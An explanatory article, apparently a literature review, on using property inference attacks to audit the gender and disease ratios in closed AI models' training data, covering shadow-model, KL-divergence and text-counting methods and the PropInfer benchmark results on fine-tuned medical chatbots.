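# Using property inference attacks to audit the training data of closed AI models

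## What property inference is and what an outside auditor can see

Property inference, which some researchers call distribution inference, means estimating an aggregate fact about a machine-learning model's training data using only access to the model. A typical target is the share of women among the patients in a medical dataset. The technique began as an attack in security research. Suri and Evans (2022), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, credit Ateniese and colleagues with first identifying the threat, in work that recovered speakers' accents from a speech-recognition model.

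An auditor could use the same technique. Many commercial AI models are closed. The company publishes neither the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) nor its training data, and outsiders can use the model only through a product or an API (an interface for programs). A regulator, journalist or researcher may still want to know whether the training data under-represent women, how much of the data is synthetic (written by another model), or whether the company trained its model on a rival's outputs (distillation).

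### How a share in the data becomes a share in the answers

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Given a stretch of text, it produces a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training runs real text through the model and nudges the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Formally, training minimises the loss

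L = −Σ log f(tᵢ | t₀, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where f is the probability the model gives to token tᵢ after all the tokens before it.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 patient dialogues, and the opening "I am a 40-year-old" continues with "woman" in 70% of them and "man" in 30%. If the model gives probability p to "woman" and 1 − p to "man", its average loss at that point is −(0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p)), which is smallest at p = 0.7. Training the model to predict the dialogues therefore also stores their gender ratio in its parameters, and anyone who has the model complete the opening 1,000 times will get "woman" roughly 700 times. In practice the match is less exact, because real training only approximates this optimum and other phrases affect the same parameters. The example still shows why Suri and Evans find these attacks hard to separate from the ordinary purpose of statistical learning,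 which is to capture regularities in data.

A classifier outputs labels such as "smiling" or "spam" rather than text, so an auditor has to look for traces of its training data in the pattern of its errors and confidence. *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2022) bases its method on overfitting, the tendency of a model to do better on inputs close to its training examples. A group with few training examples has fewer such inputs, so the model tends to do worse on that group.

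### The definition as a game

Suri and Evans define property inference as a game between a trainer and an adversary. Both know a base distribution D, say emails with the labels "spam" and "not spam". Both also know two ways of altering it, G₀ and G₁. In their example, G₀ changes the mix so that 80% of the emails are negative in tone, and G₁ so that 50% are. The game then runs as follows:

1. The trainer tosses a fair coin, which gives b = 0 or b = 1, and hides the result.
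2. The trainer draws a training set S from the altered distribution G_b(D).
3. The trainer trains a model M on S.
4. The adversary gets access to M.
5. The adversary guesses b.

The adversary's advantage is the probability that it guesses "1" when b is 1, minus the probability that it guesses "1" when b is 0. The advantage is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for guessing that is always right. If a fair coin flip decides b, an adversary with advantage Adv is right (1 + Adv)/2 of the time. Even an adversary that sees no model, only one email from the training set, and guesses "80%" whenever that email is negative has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and is right 65% of the time.

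The game has only two possible answers, and the adversary picks both. An auditor would usually rather have a number. For that version of the task, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, take a function P that equals 1 when a record x has the property and 0 when it does not, and set out to estimate

r = (1/n) Σ P(xᵢ)

over the n records of the training set. This is the property ratio. If 7,000 of the hospital's 10,000 dialogues come from women, r is 0.7. Strictly, the game concerns the distribution behind the data and the formula concerns the records actually drawn, but with 10,000 records the two will seldom differ by more than a percentage point.

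### Membership inference, extraction and bias testing

Property inference looks for aggregate facts about the training data, while the related technique of membership inference tests whether one particular record was in it. Differential privacy is a family of methods that add noise during training to hide any single person's contribution. As Suri and Evans point out, these methods still leave aggregate facts exposed, because their designers wanted accurate aggregates.

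Extraction means getting a model to reproduce training records word for word. An auditor could estimate the proportion of women in the training data by counting them in a few hundred extracted records, but Huang and colleagues warn that this often fails because extracted records are typically a biased sample.

Property inference is most easily confused with ordinary bias testing, which compares a model's behaviour across groups but doesn't identify the cause of any difference. A face-recognition model may do worse on one group because the training set contained few such faces, but the learning algorithm or the choice of input features can produce the same gap. Juarez and colleagues trained income classifiers on Californian census records, 80% of which described men, yet the classifiers were more accurate on women (80.3%) than on men (77.5%). An auditor who assumed that the group with lower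 accuracy was under-represented would have wrongly concluded that the data contained fewer men. Across the milder skews they tested on this task, that assumption was wrong more often than right. The cause matters because collecting more balanced data fixes a gap only if unbalanced data produced it.

### Which stage of training

Companies usually train a language model in stages, each with its own data. Pretraining uses a very large, general collection of text. Fine-tuning continues on a smaller, specialised set, such as the hospital's dialogues. In preference training, people or programs judge the model's answers, and the company then trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred.

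The statement "half of the training data concerns women" must therefore specify a training stage before it can be judged true or false. When a medical chatbot invents a patient, the patient's sex depends on pretraining, the fine-tuning dialogues and whatever the preference stage rewarded. It also depends on how the fine-tuning was done. Huang and colleagues, whose ratios all refer to fine-tuning data, compare models trained on whole dialogues with models trained only to produce the doctor's reply. Reply-only training computes no loss on the patient's words, so a detail that appears only in the patient's question affects the model much less.

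### Text, probabilities, weights

What an auditor can compute depends on their level of access to the model. Policy papers describe black-box, grey-box and white-box access. For language models, it is more useful to distinguish text access, probability access and weight access.

An auditor with text access can send prompts and read the answers. The basic procedure is to collect many answers, label each one (for example, as woman, man or unclear), discard the unclear ones and calculate the share of the rest with each label. With a thousand usable answers, the margin of sampling error is about three percentage points. The auditor can also train shadow models on data of known composition, then compare how often words that hint at the property appear in their answers and in those of the audited model.

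With probability access, the auditor also sees the probability of each token. The hospital model's 0.7 for "woman" can then come from a single query instead of a thousand samples. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) stresses that this lets evaluators estimate a model's distribution of answers directly. But "probability access" can refer to two services. One returns probabilities for the tokens the model has just generated. The other scores a text that the auditor supplies, which the auditor needs in order to measure how probable a given document is under the model. Some closed APIs offer only the first, according to *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026).

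Token probabilities are becoming harder to get. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a survey of OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many providers' models. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned token probabilities, and none returned them for more than the 20 most likely tokens at each position. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Google offered them for Gemini 2.5 Pro but withdrew them starting with 3.0 Pro, and that Anthropic has never offered them for Claude.

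With weight access, the auditor has the model's parameters. The auditor can score any text, read the model's internal activity, train the model further, or feed the parameters to a second model that predicts the property ratio. For a closed model, this requires the company's consent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that outside evaluators often get no more than black-box API access, and that developers can refuse even this. A company willing to go further could open the training data itself, and the auditor could then find the ratio by counting.

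The research literature's labels for attacks need careful reading. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) calls its main attack black-box, although the attack uses the model's confidence in each possible label, which an auditor who sees only the model's answers would not have. A "black-box" success therefore does not automatically carry over to a chat window. Huang and colleagues use "grey-box" to mean that the attacker knows the training method and holds auxiliary data resembling the hidden set.

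More queries and computing power sometimes help an auditor more than deeper access does. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied all three together. Queries and computing power mattered more than deeper access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, but access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's response to a different input as the real one. None of their tasks concerned training data, so these results only hint at what matters for property inference. Suri and colleagues did find, though, that their property inference attack on confidence scores beat the best known attack on weights in most settings.

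### From attacker to auditor

An attacker profits from being right more often than chance. A trader who can tell, 65% of the time, whether a company's internal emails have turned gloomy has valuable information, and wrong guesses cost little if the trader makes many bets. So researchers report an attack as a success when its advantage over chance is clearly above zero, which is a low bar. Suri and colleagues note that before their own stronger attack, the best attacks in most settings revealed no more than someone could learn from one or two records drawn from the training distribution.

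An auditor has to defend a claim about one named company, for instance that women account for less than 30% of its fine-tuning records. The auditor is judging only one model, so errors can't average out over many trials. The true figure also may not be among the values the test considers. A test built to choose between 50% and 80% will return one of the two even if the real figure is 65%.

Juarez and colleagues rewrote the game with an auditor as the player. Their auditor knows the distribution the company should have used, but not the alternative it may have used. The auditor trains control models on the proper distribution, measures how much the test result varies among them by chance, and flags the audited model only if its result lies beyond that range. They set the threshold so that the test wrongly flags 10% of sound models. They did not measure how often a flag is correct, because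 that depends on how common skewed training sets are among commercial models, which nobody knows. If one model in ten were skewed and the test caught 80% of those, a hundred audits would yield eight correct flags and nine false ones.

A company's cooperation only partly solves the auditor's problem. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) consider a company that hands over its model's weights to show a regulator or customer that its training data meet a required ratio. The test must distinguish that ratio from all others, even if the company cheats. With wrongful approvals held to 5%, their test recognised every compliant census classifier when the required share of women was 0% or 100%, but only 13% of them when the requirement was 50%, give or take ten points. Most real requirements would lie in the middle of the range,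 and Duddu and colleagues conclude that the inference cannot be used on its own, so they combine it with a cryptographic check of the data.

### Different data, same answers

Better statistics will not remove an underlying difficulty, which is that models trained on different datasets can produce similar output. Suppose two companies each fine-tune a chatbot on 10,000 patient dialogues. Company A's dataset has as many women as men. Company B's has far more women, but its engineers want balanced output, so they repeat the men's dialogues more often during training.

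| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues from women | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Dialogues from men | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Property ratio (women) | 50% | 70% |
| Repetitions of each woman's dialogue | 4 | 3 |
| Repetitions of each man's dialogue | 4 | 7 |
| Total presentations, women / men | 20,000 / 20,000 | 21,000 / 21,000 |
| Women among the patients the chatbot invents | about 50% | about 50% |

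An auditor who counts women in the answers and assumes that the company treated all its records alike will report 50% for both companies, which is wrong by 20 points for Company B. More queries make the result more misleading because they shrink the margin of error around the wrong number. A model depends on both its training data and how the company trained it. In the standard games, the player knows the training procedure, but the auditor of a closed model sees only the model and has to make assumptions about the procedure to infer anything about the data.

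Preference training can have the same effect as Company B's repetitions. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on whole medical dialogues in which women made up 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients. Without changing the fine-tuning data, they then used preference training to push the share of women in the answers towards 50%. Before this step, estimates made by counting women in the answers were off by 3.5 percentage points on average. Afterwards they were off by 17.4 or 13.6 points, depending on the training method, which is no better than guessing 50% every time. The quality of the medical answers hardly changed. Comparing word counts against shadow models was more reliable. Its error rose from 3.3 points to 6.9 or 8.2, so preference training had not removed every trace of the original ratio. Huang and colleagues present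 the technique as a way to protect confidential data, but acknowledge that a company could use it to hide demographic bias.

Even an auditor with access to a model's weights cannot prove from them alone which records a company used. Each step of training averages the adjustments that a small batch of examples calls for, and quite different batches can have nearly the same average. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) use this fact to replace the examples in a training run, batch by batch, and still reach practically the same parameters. They argue that even two datasets with no records in common can lead to the same model. Finding such replacements takes a deliberate search by someone who holds the training log, so there is no reason to expect honest companies to produce matching models by accident.

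## Gender ratios in the training data of classifiers

Most of what researchers know about property inference comes from classifiers small enough to retrain hundreds of times. Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) had industrial espionage in mind when they wrote the earliest study, *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*. They imagined two firms selling speech-recognition software that uses the same published algorithm. If one product works better, its training recordings are probably the reason, and a rival who learned what kinds of voices the recordings contain could copy the advantage.

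Ateniese and colleagues used a hidden Markov model as their speech recogniser. It treats speech as a sequence of hidden states, each with its own probabilities of producing different sounds. They trained some models only on speakers of Indian English and others only on speakers with other accents. For each phoneme (a unit of sound), a trained model stores 25 averages and 25 variances. They turned these numbers into one row of a table, labelled the row "Indian" or "not Indian", and trained a decision tree on 5,420 rows. The tree labelled 91% of 1,016 new rows correctly. When they kept only the five phonemes that differed most between accents, accuracy rose to 97%.

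They also attacked support vector machines, an older type of classifier, which they had trained to separate web traffic from address look-ups. A second decision tree predicted whether all or none of a machine's web traffic examples came from visits to Google's search engine, again with more than 90% accuracy. These were easy targets because a support vector machine keeps some of its training examples as part of the model.

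Both properties were all-or-nothing, and Ateniese and colleagues chose such strongly biased training sets to show that the attack could work at all. Their scores count single phonemes or stored examples, so they don't measure how often the attack would judge a whole model correctly. The attack needed the model's parameters, which they argued a buyer could extract from the software. They tested no commercial product because they could not get legal permission, and an outside auditor may face the same obstacle.

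### The shadow-model attack

Later attacks follow the same procedure. An auditor who suspects that a lender trained its credit classifier on too few women would proceed like this:

1. Collect auxiliary data, meaning records of loan applicants who resemble the lender's.
2. Draw many training sets from these records, half of them with 50% women and half with 20%. Keep the size of the sets and the share of repaid loans the same throughout.
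3. Train a classifier on each set. These are the shadow models.
4. Turn each shadow model into a list of numbers, its features. With weight access, these can be the model's parameters. Otherwise they are its outputs for a fixed list of test applicants.
5. Train a second classifier, the meta-classifier, to predict from the features whether a shadow model's training set had 50% or 20% women.
6. Compute the same features for the lender's model and give them to the meta-classifier.

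To estimate the gender ratio instead of choosing between two candidate ratios, the auditor trains shadow models at many ratios, such as every ten percentage points from 0% to 100%, and has the second model predict a number.

Neural networks complicate the use of parameters as features. Swapping two units, called neurons, within a layer, together with their connections, reorders the weights without changing any output. A layer of ten neurons has about 3.6 million equivalent orderings. *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs* (Ganju, 2018) compared three ways to handle this: sorting the weights, treating the network as a graph, and treating each layer as an unordered set of neurons. The last worked best. Its meta-classifier processes each neuron's weights separately and then adds up the results, so the order doesn't matter. This method became the standard attack on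 weights after *Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations* (Ganju, Wang and colleagues, 2018) was presented at a security conference.

One of their tests used a classifier that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. As Suri and Evans recount, the meta-classifier distinguished training sets with 38% women from those with 65% women 97% of the time. Suri and Evans reproduced that figure under the original conditions. Accuracy fell to 62% when they made sure that attacker and target shared no records, and that the two kinds of training set had the same size and the same proportion of high earners. They concluded that the original attack had mostly picked up other differences between the datasets, not the share of women. An auditor who made this mistake would see near-perfect results in trial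 runs and then accuse companies because of differences unrelated to gender.

### Simpler tests on outputs

The Loss Test takes the least compute of the tests in Suri and Evans's paper and needs no shadow models. The auditor assembles one test set with 50% women and another with 20%, has the target model classify both, and infers that the training data had the same ratio as the test set on which the model is more accurate. This assumes that a model does best on data like its training data. But if women's incomes are easier to predict than men's, every model will do better on the test set with more women, whatever its training data. On the census task, the Loss Test was barely more accurate than random guessing.

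In the Threshold Test, the auditor trains 50 shadow models at each of two candidate ratios, measures their accuracy on the same test set, and finds the cut-off that best separates the two groups. The auditor then infers the target model's ratio from which side of the cut-off its accuracy falls on. In about 30% of Suri and Evans's experiments, this test beat the meta-classifier, which needed 800 shadow models per ratio and access to the target's weights.

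Accuracy reduces a model's behaviour to a single figure. *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, the follow-up by Suri and colleagues, uses the model's probabilities for each test record instead. Its attack measures how far the target's probabilities M lie from those of a shadow model N with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(N‖M) = Σ N(c) log(N(c) / M(c)),

summed over the possible labels c. Suppose the target gives one person a 70% chance of a high income. A shadow model trained on 50% women gives 72%, and one trained on 20% women gives 60%. The divergences are about 0.001 and 0.023, so on this person the target behaves more like the first. The attack averages over many test records, repeats the comparison for many pairs of shadow models, and takes a vote.

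Suri and colleagues measured how accurately three attacks could distinguish models trained on data with 50% women from models trained on data with 20% women. The following table gives their results. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Task of the classifier | Threshold Test | KL attack | Meta-classifier on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict high income from census records | 50.0% | 89.8% | 78.6% |
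| Predict the surgical procedure from hospital records | 50.0% | 89.3% | 50.0% |
| Detect smiles in photographs of celebrities | 54.4% | 89.6% | 57.6% |
| Judge from a hand X-ray whether a patient is over 11 | 90.0% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The KL attack did far better than the Threshold Test on three of the four tasks, and it beat the weight-based attack on all four. Suri and colleagues suggest that the meta-classifier struggles because it has to find the relevant pattern among a very large number of parameters.

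However, a 30-point gap is wide, and smaller gaps can be undetectable. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) reports a black-box attack on census classifiers that tried to distinguish training sets with 30% women from those with 50%. With 32 shadow models per ratio, it was right 51% of the time. The complete absence of a group is much easier to detect. On the census task, Suri and Evans's meta-classifiers were close to 100% accurate whenever one of the two training sets contained no women or no men. An auditor therefore has a better chance of showing that a company left women out entirely than that it included too few.

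Suri and Evans also trained meta-classifiers to estimate the share of women directly from the weights. The typical error (root mean square) was 23 percentage points for the census models, 17 for the smile detectors and 3 for the X-ray models. Always guessing 50% would give an error of about 32 points on the first two tasks and 20 on the third. Only the X-ray estimates are precise enough for an audit, and Suri and Evans could not explain why the method works so much better on those models. An auditor cannot tell in advance how precise the estimates will be for a company's model, and would have to test the method on shadow models held back for the purpose.

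### Converting accuracy into records

An accuracy of 90% means little without knowing how far apart the two ratios were. Suri and Evans therefore convert accuracy into a number of training records. They ask how many records someone would have to draw at random from the training distribution to do as well as the attack. Let a be the smaller ratio, b the larger and ω the attack's accuracy. Then

n = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log(m),

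where m is the larger of a/b and (1 − b)/(1 − a).

For the KL attack on the census models, a = 0.2, b = 0.5 and ω = 0.898. The numerator is log(4 × 0.898 × 0.102) = log(0.366) = −1.00. The two candidates for m are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The larger is used, so the denominator is log(0.625) = −0.47. Dividing gives n ≈ 2.1 records. For the X-ray models, with an accuracy of 99.9%, the same calculation gives about 12. An attack that could distinguish 50% from 52% with 95% accuracy would give n ≈ 42, because separating such close ratios requires a much larger sample.

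The figure of 2.1 is a minimum. Suri and Evans derive the formula from an upper limit on what n records can reveal, and a real sample of that size reveals less. Someone who counted the women in a random sample would need about 15 records to tell 20% from 50% with 89% accuracy. A sample that small estimates the share of women with a margin of error of about 25 points either way. If a company let an auditor inspect a hundred randomly chosen records, the auditor would learn more about the share of women than from the strongest of these attacks on the company's census-style model.

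If an attack estimates the ratio r directly with mean squared error e, counting would give the same error with a sample of n = r(1 − r)/e records. The average n was 8.8 for the census models, 10.6 for the smile detectors and 269 for the X-ray models.

### When the shadow models differ from the target

In the experiments so far, the attacker trained shadow models in the same way as the target, which the auditor of a closed model often can't do. Suri and colleagues removed these advantages one at a time. The accuracies below are averages over ten tests, each comparing 50% women with a different percentage between 0% and 100%.

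| Change in conditions | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow models are linear, target is a small neural network | Income | 82.5% | 56.6% |
| Shadow models reuse a pretrained image network, target starts from scratch | Smiles | 85.3% | 71.0% |
| Target's training adds differential-privacy noise, shadow models' training does not | Income | 82.5% | 69.3% |
| Auditor sees only labels, no probabilities | Smiles | 85.3% | 77.8% |
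| 5 shadow models per ratio instead of 50 | Income | 82.5% | 73.0% |

Shadow networks with three layers worked as well on two-layer targets as two-layer ones did, so a small mismatch in architecture did no harm. The attack worked less well when the shadow models had a much lower capacity to learn than the target. Knowing the training procedure also helps a great deal. When the attacker trained the shadow models with the same privacy noise as the target, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 86.4%. An auditor should therefore ask the company for the model's architecture and training settings, which it may be more willing to disclose than its data.

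Rebalancing, as in the earlier example of Company B, is a harder problem. When Suri and colleagues duplicated records from the smaller group in the census data before training, the attack's average accuracy fell from 82.5% to 51.9%, while the classifier's accuracy at its own task fell by less than one percentage point.

Nobody in this line of work has measured how auxiliary data that differ from the target's training data affect the attack. Suri and colleagues split one dataset between attacker and target, and they call such matching data a strong and often unrealistic assumption. *Property Inference Attacks with Fully-Connected Neural Networks* (Berthold, 2025), a thesis that extends Ganju's attack from two ratios to as many as twenty bands, says the same. If an auditor trained shadow models on national census records and the lender trained on applicants from one city, the meta-classifier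 could mistake the local pattern of incomes for a difference in gender. The fall from 97% to 62% shows how much accuracy can come from such differences.

### Properties unrelated to the task

A classifier should be more likely to learn a property that helps with its task. Suri and colleagues tested this on the celebrity photographs with four pairs of task and property. For models that detect open mouths, the property "wavy hair" has almost no correlation with the task, and the KL attack averaged only 62%. With correlations of 0.14 (smiles and women) and 0.28 (sex and youth), it averaged 85% and 86%. At 0.42 (open mouths and high cheekbones), it fell to 77%. Some correlation seems necessary for this attack, but stronger correlation doesn't steadily improve it.

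On wavy hair, the meta-classifier, which uses the model's weights, averaged 86%, while the KL attack, which uses only its outputs, averaged 62%. When comparing ratios of 50% and 20%, they reached 92% and 57%. The ratio affected the parameters in ways that were hardly detectable in the outputs. A negative result from an output-based test is therefore weak evidence that the training data were balanced, especially when the property has little to do with the model's task.

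### Which classifiers an auditor could test

Auditing a small credit or hiring classifier doesn't require much computing power. In *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks*, training 32 shadow models per ratio for the census task took 12.8 hours, and a method that lets shadow models share components cut this to 0.9 hours with about the same accuracy. Suitable data is harder to get. A financial regulator that already holds loan applications from similar lenders could build credible shadow models, but a journalist with public census files probably could not. The auditor also has to submit hundreds or thousands of invented applicants to the classifier, ideally receiving a score for each rather than just "approve" or "reject".

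The company has little reason to refuse on privacy grounds. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference poses no significant privacy risk, because it reveals a general fact about the dataset and nothing about a particular person. With a well-matched set-up, the result could justify a demand for the training records, but not a fine. A test that is right 90% of the time in the laboratory would wrongly flag about one in ten honest lenders if its error rate were the same for honest and dishonest lenders.

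The method is impractical for a model that is expensive to train. Fifty shadow models at each of two ratios require 100 training runs, and even five at each require ten. Nobody will repeat the training of a leading language model ten times to learn whether its data were nearer 20% or 50% women. Attacks on weights need even more, at 800 shadow models per ratio. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, consider them impractical for complex models and work from outputs instead, but their attack still requires shadow models trained on data from the same distribution. Much less training is needed if the auditor wants to know only about the fine-tuning data and can start from the same pretrained model as the company, because each shadow model then needs only a short final stage of training.

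## Patient gender and disease rates in fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning a shadow model takes only hours if the auditor can get the pretrained base model the company started from. It was unclear whether older attacks would work on fine-tuned language models until Huang and colleagues presented PropInfer at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. PropInfer is a benchmark, a fixed set of data and tasks for comparing attacks. The attacker gets a fine-tuned medical chatbot and must estimate what share of the patients in its training dialogues were women or had a certain kind of illness.

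### The ChatDoctor dialogues

The dialogues come from ChatDoctor, a public collection of patients' medical questions with a doctor's reply to each. Some patients state their sex, others reveal it by mentioning a pregnancy, and some questions come from parents asking about a son or daughter. Huang and colleagues searched for dialogues with words such as "pregnant" or "son", had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each patient as female, male, both or unclear, and kept only the clear cases. That left 29,791 dialogues, 64% of them about female patients. The researchers checked 100 labels by hand and agreed with all of them.

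They drew training sets of 6,500 dialogues from about half of these dialogues and kept the other half as auxiliary data for the attacker. Women made up 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients in each training set, with three sets for each share. They then fine-tuned three open models on each set. The models were Llama-1 and Llama-3 from Meta and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, each with roughly seven or eight billion parameters. Llama-1 and Pythia are older than ChatDoctor, so the dialogues can't have been in their pretraining data, but they may have been in Llama-3's.

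They trained on every set in two ways, once on the whole dialogues and once on the doctor's answers alone.

### Counting patients in generated text

The simpler attack is the basic counting procedure for text access. The auditor asks the chatbot to complete a patient's message that begins, for example, "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", and GPT-4o labels each invented patient as a woman (1), a man (0) or unclear. For a prompt t, let S\*ₜ be the set of completions with a clear label, and P̂(s) the label of completion s. The estimated share of women is

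r̂ₜ = (1/|S\*ₜ|) Σ P̂(s),

summed over the completions in S\*ₜ. With a list T of several prompts, the auditor averages the results:

r̂ = (1/|T|) Σ r̂ₜ.

If a prompt produces 1,100 women, 900 men and 300 unclear patients, r̂ₜ is 1,100/2,000, or 55%.

Huang and colleagues generated 2,000 completions for each of three prompts. The estimates were off by an average of 1.1 percentage points on Llama-3 models that had learned whole dialogues, 2.6 points on Llama-1 and 3.8 on Pythia. With 500 completions, the error for Llama-3 was already below two points. The wording of the prompt mattered more than the number of completions. Estimates from a single prompt were off by as much as 5.2 points on Llama-3 and 6.6 on Pythia, and averaging over the three prompts usually reduced the error.

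The results also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how closely a chatbot's random choice of words follows its probabilities. At temperature 1 it follows them exactly. At temperature T, a model that gives "woman" probability p and "man" probability 1 − p will write "woman" with probability

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

At T = 0.5, a share of 30% becomes 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or 16%. Huang and colleagues measured 20% in that case, and 87% for a model trained on 70% women. A low temperature therefore exaggerates the majority group's share, while a high one narrows the gap between the groups. At T = 1.5, they measured 42% and 65%. An auditor who knows the temperature can reverse the formula, which corrects the measured 20% to 33% and the 87% to 72%, but someone using a closed product through its chat window usually doesn't know it. Even at temperature 1, the estimate in this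 test was 36% for a true share of 30%, although the error for the same kind of model was only 0.6 points in the main experiment. The error figure of about one point may therefore be slightly too low.

Real data would cause another problem, which PropInfer avoids by removing patients of unclear sex before training. Suppose a hospital's dialogues are half from women and half from men, but 60% of the women reveal their sex and only 40% of the men do, because women mention periods and pregnancies. A chatbot that imitates these dialogues perfectly will produce three identifiable women for every two identifiable men, so an auditor who discards the unclear cases will report 60% women.

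### When the model learns only the answers

The counting attack failed on most of the models that had learned only the doctor's answers. The table gives its average error in percentage points at each true share of women.

| Base model | What the model learned | 30% women | 50% women | 70% women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | Whole dialogues | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3 | Answers only | 23.6 | 5.8 | 14.0 |
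| Llama-1 | Whole dialogues | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Llama-1 | Answers only | 36.5 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| Pythia | Whole dialogues | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| Pythia | Answers only | 46.8 | 23.5 | 10.3 |

Always guessing 50% would give an average error of 13.3 points. With answers-only training, the counting attack did worse than that on all three models, with errors of 14.5 points on Llama-3, 17.8 on Llama-1 and 26.8 on Pythia.

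Huang and colleagues suspect that the errors come from the base models. Before fine-tuning on ChatDoctor, 62.6% of the patients invented by Llama-3 were women, compared with 64.2% for Llama-1 and 67.7% for Pythia. Patients usually reveal their sex in the question, and answers-only training doesn't teach the model to write questions. When an auditor asks for one, the model relies largely on what it learned in pretraining. This would explain why the errors are largest when the share of women is 30%, which is furthest from what the base models produce.

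The size of the errors fits this explanation for the two Llama models. An error of 36.5 points at a true 30% can only be an overestimate, so the auditor would have reported about 66% for Llama-1, close to the base model's 64%. If the Llama-3 errors are also towards its base model's figure, the auditor's estimate would have barely changed, at about 54%, 56% and 56% for models trained on data with 30%, 50% and 70% women.

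Pythia fits less well. When the true share was 30%, the auditor would have reported about 77%, which is further from the truth than the base model's 68%. Pythia and Llama-1 couldn't follow instructions, so they first went through general instruction training, which may have changed the ratio among the invented patients. An auditor therefore can't correct the estimate by assuming that it lies between the base model's ratio and the true one.

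*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) describes answers-only training as the most common way to teach a model to follow instructions. A recent handbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), recommends it on the grounds that learning the questions wastes training effort and can make the model memorise them. Earlier work that Chatterjee and colleagues cite found whole-dialogue training useful mainly when questions are long and answers short, or when there are few examples.

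Some companies may start to train on the question as well as the answer. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models with different weights on the two, and compared them across 75 combinations of model, dataset and test. In 43 of these, the best model was trained with at least some weight on the question. Training this way would leave more information about patients in the model than training on answers only, but PropInfer covers only the two extremes and gives no error rate for anything in between.

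### A narrow interval around a wrong number

Suppose a company fine-tunes Llama-3 on doctors' answers from dialogues in which 30% of the patients are women. An auditor collects 2,000 usable completions and finds 1,072 women, or 53.6%, which is what an overestimate of 23.6 points would produce. The usual 95% interval for a proportion is

r̂ ± 1.96 √(r̂(1 − r̂)/n).

The patients include more than two men for every woman. With r̂ = 0.536 and n = 2,000, the square root is 0.011, and the interval extends 2.2 percentage points either side of the estimate. The auditor would therefore wrongly report that women make up between 51.4% and 55.8% of the patients, and might add that the data are well balanced.

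The formula correctly describes how much the count would vary if the auditor drew another 2,000 completions from the same model, but it leaves out the error from differences between the patients the model generates and the patients in its training data.

To check whether the count reflects the share of women in the training data, the auditor could fine-tune copies of the same base model on sets of dialogues with a known share, some with 30% women and some with 70%, and repeat the count on each copy. If the copies were trained the way the company trained its model and the counts for the two shares are nearly equal, counting can't measure the share of women in this kind of model's training data. The auditor would need the company to disclose which base model it used and whether it trained on the users' text or only on the answers. Neither fact reveals anything about individual patients.

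### Word frequencies

The other attack uses shadow models, with word frequencies as the features. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned 35 to 42 shadow models on data with between 20% and 80% women, and generated about 100,000 completions per prompt from each model. A word's frequency is the proportion of completions that contain it, and they used only the words whose frequency most closely followed the share of women.

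Suppose the attack used only the word "female", and the word appears in 4% of completions when 30% of the training patients are women and in 8% when 70% are. If it appears in 6% of the target model's completions, the best guess is that 50% of that model's training patients are women. The actual attack combines multiple words, from fewer than five to about seventy, depending on the base model.

The table below compares the average errors, in percentage points, of both attacks and of simply asking the chatbot. Always guessing 50% would give an error of 13.3 in every row.

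| Base model | What the model learned | Counting | Word frequencies | Asking the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | Whole dialogues | 1.1 | 3.9 | 12.7 |
| Llama-3 | Answers only | 14.5 | 8.8 | 13.0 |
| Llama-1 | Whole dialogues | 2.6 | 3.3 | 16.4 |
| Llama-1 | Answers only | 17.8 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Pythia | Whole dialogues | 3.8 | 4.4 | no answer |
| Pythia | Answers only | 26.8 | 13.1 | no answer |

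The counting attack was more accurate on models that had learned whole dialogues, and the word-frequency attack was more accurate on the rest. With an error of almost nine points, an auditor could not check, for instance, whether a company had kept the share of women between 45% and 55%. On Pythia models trained only on answers, the word-frequency attack was barely better than a constant guess.

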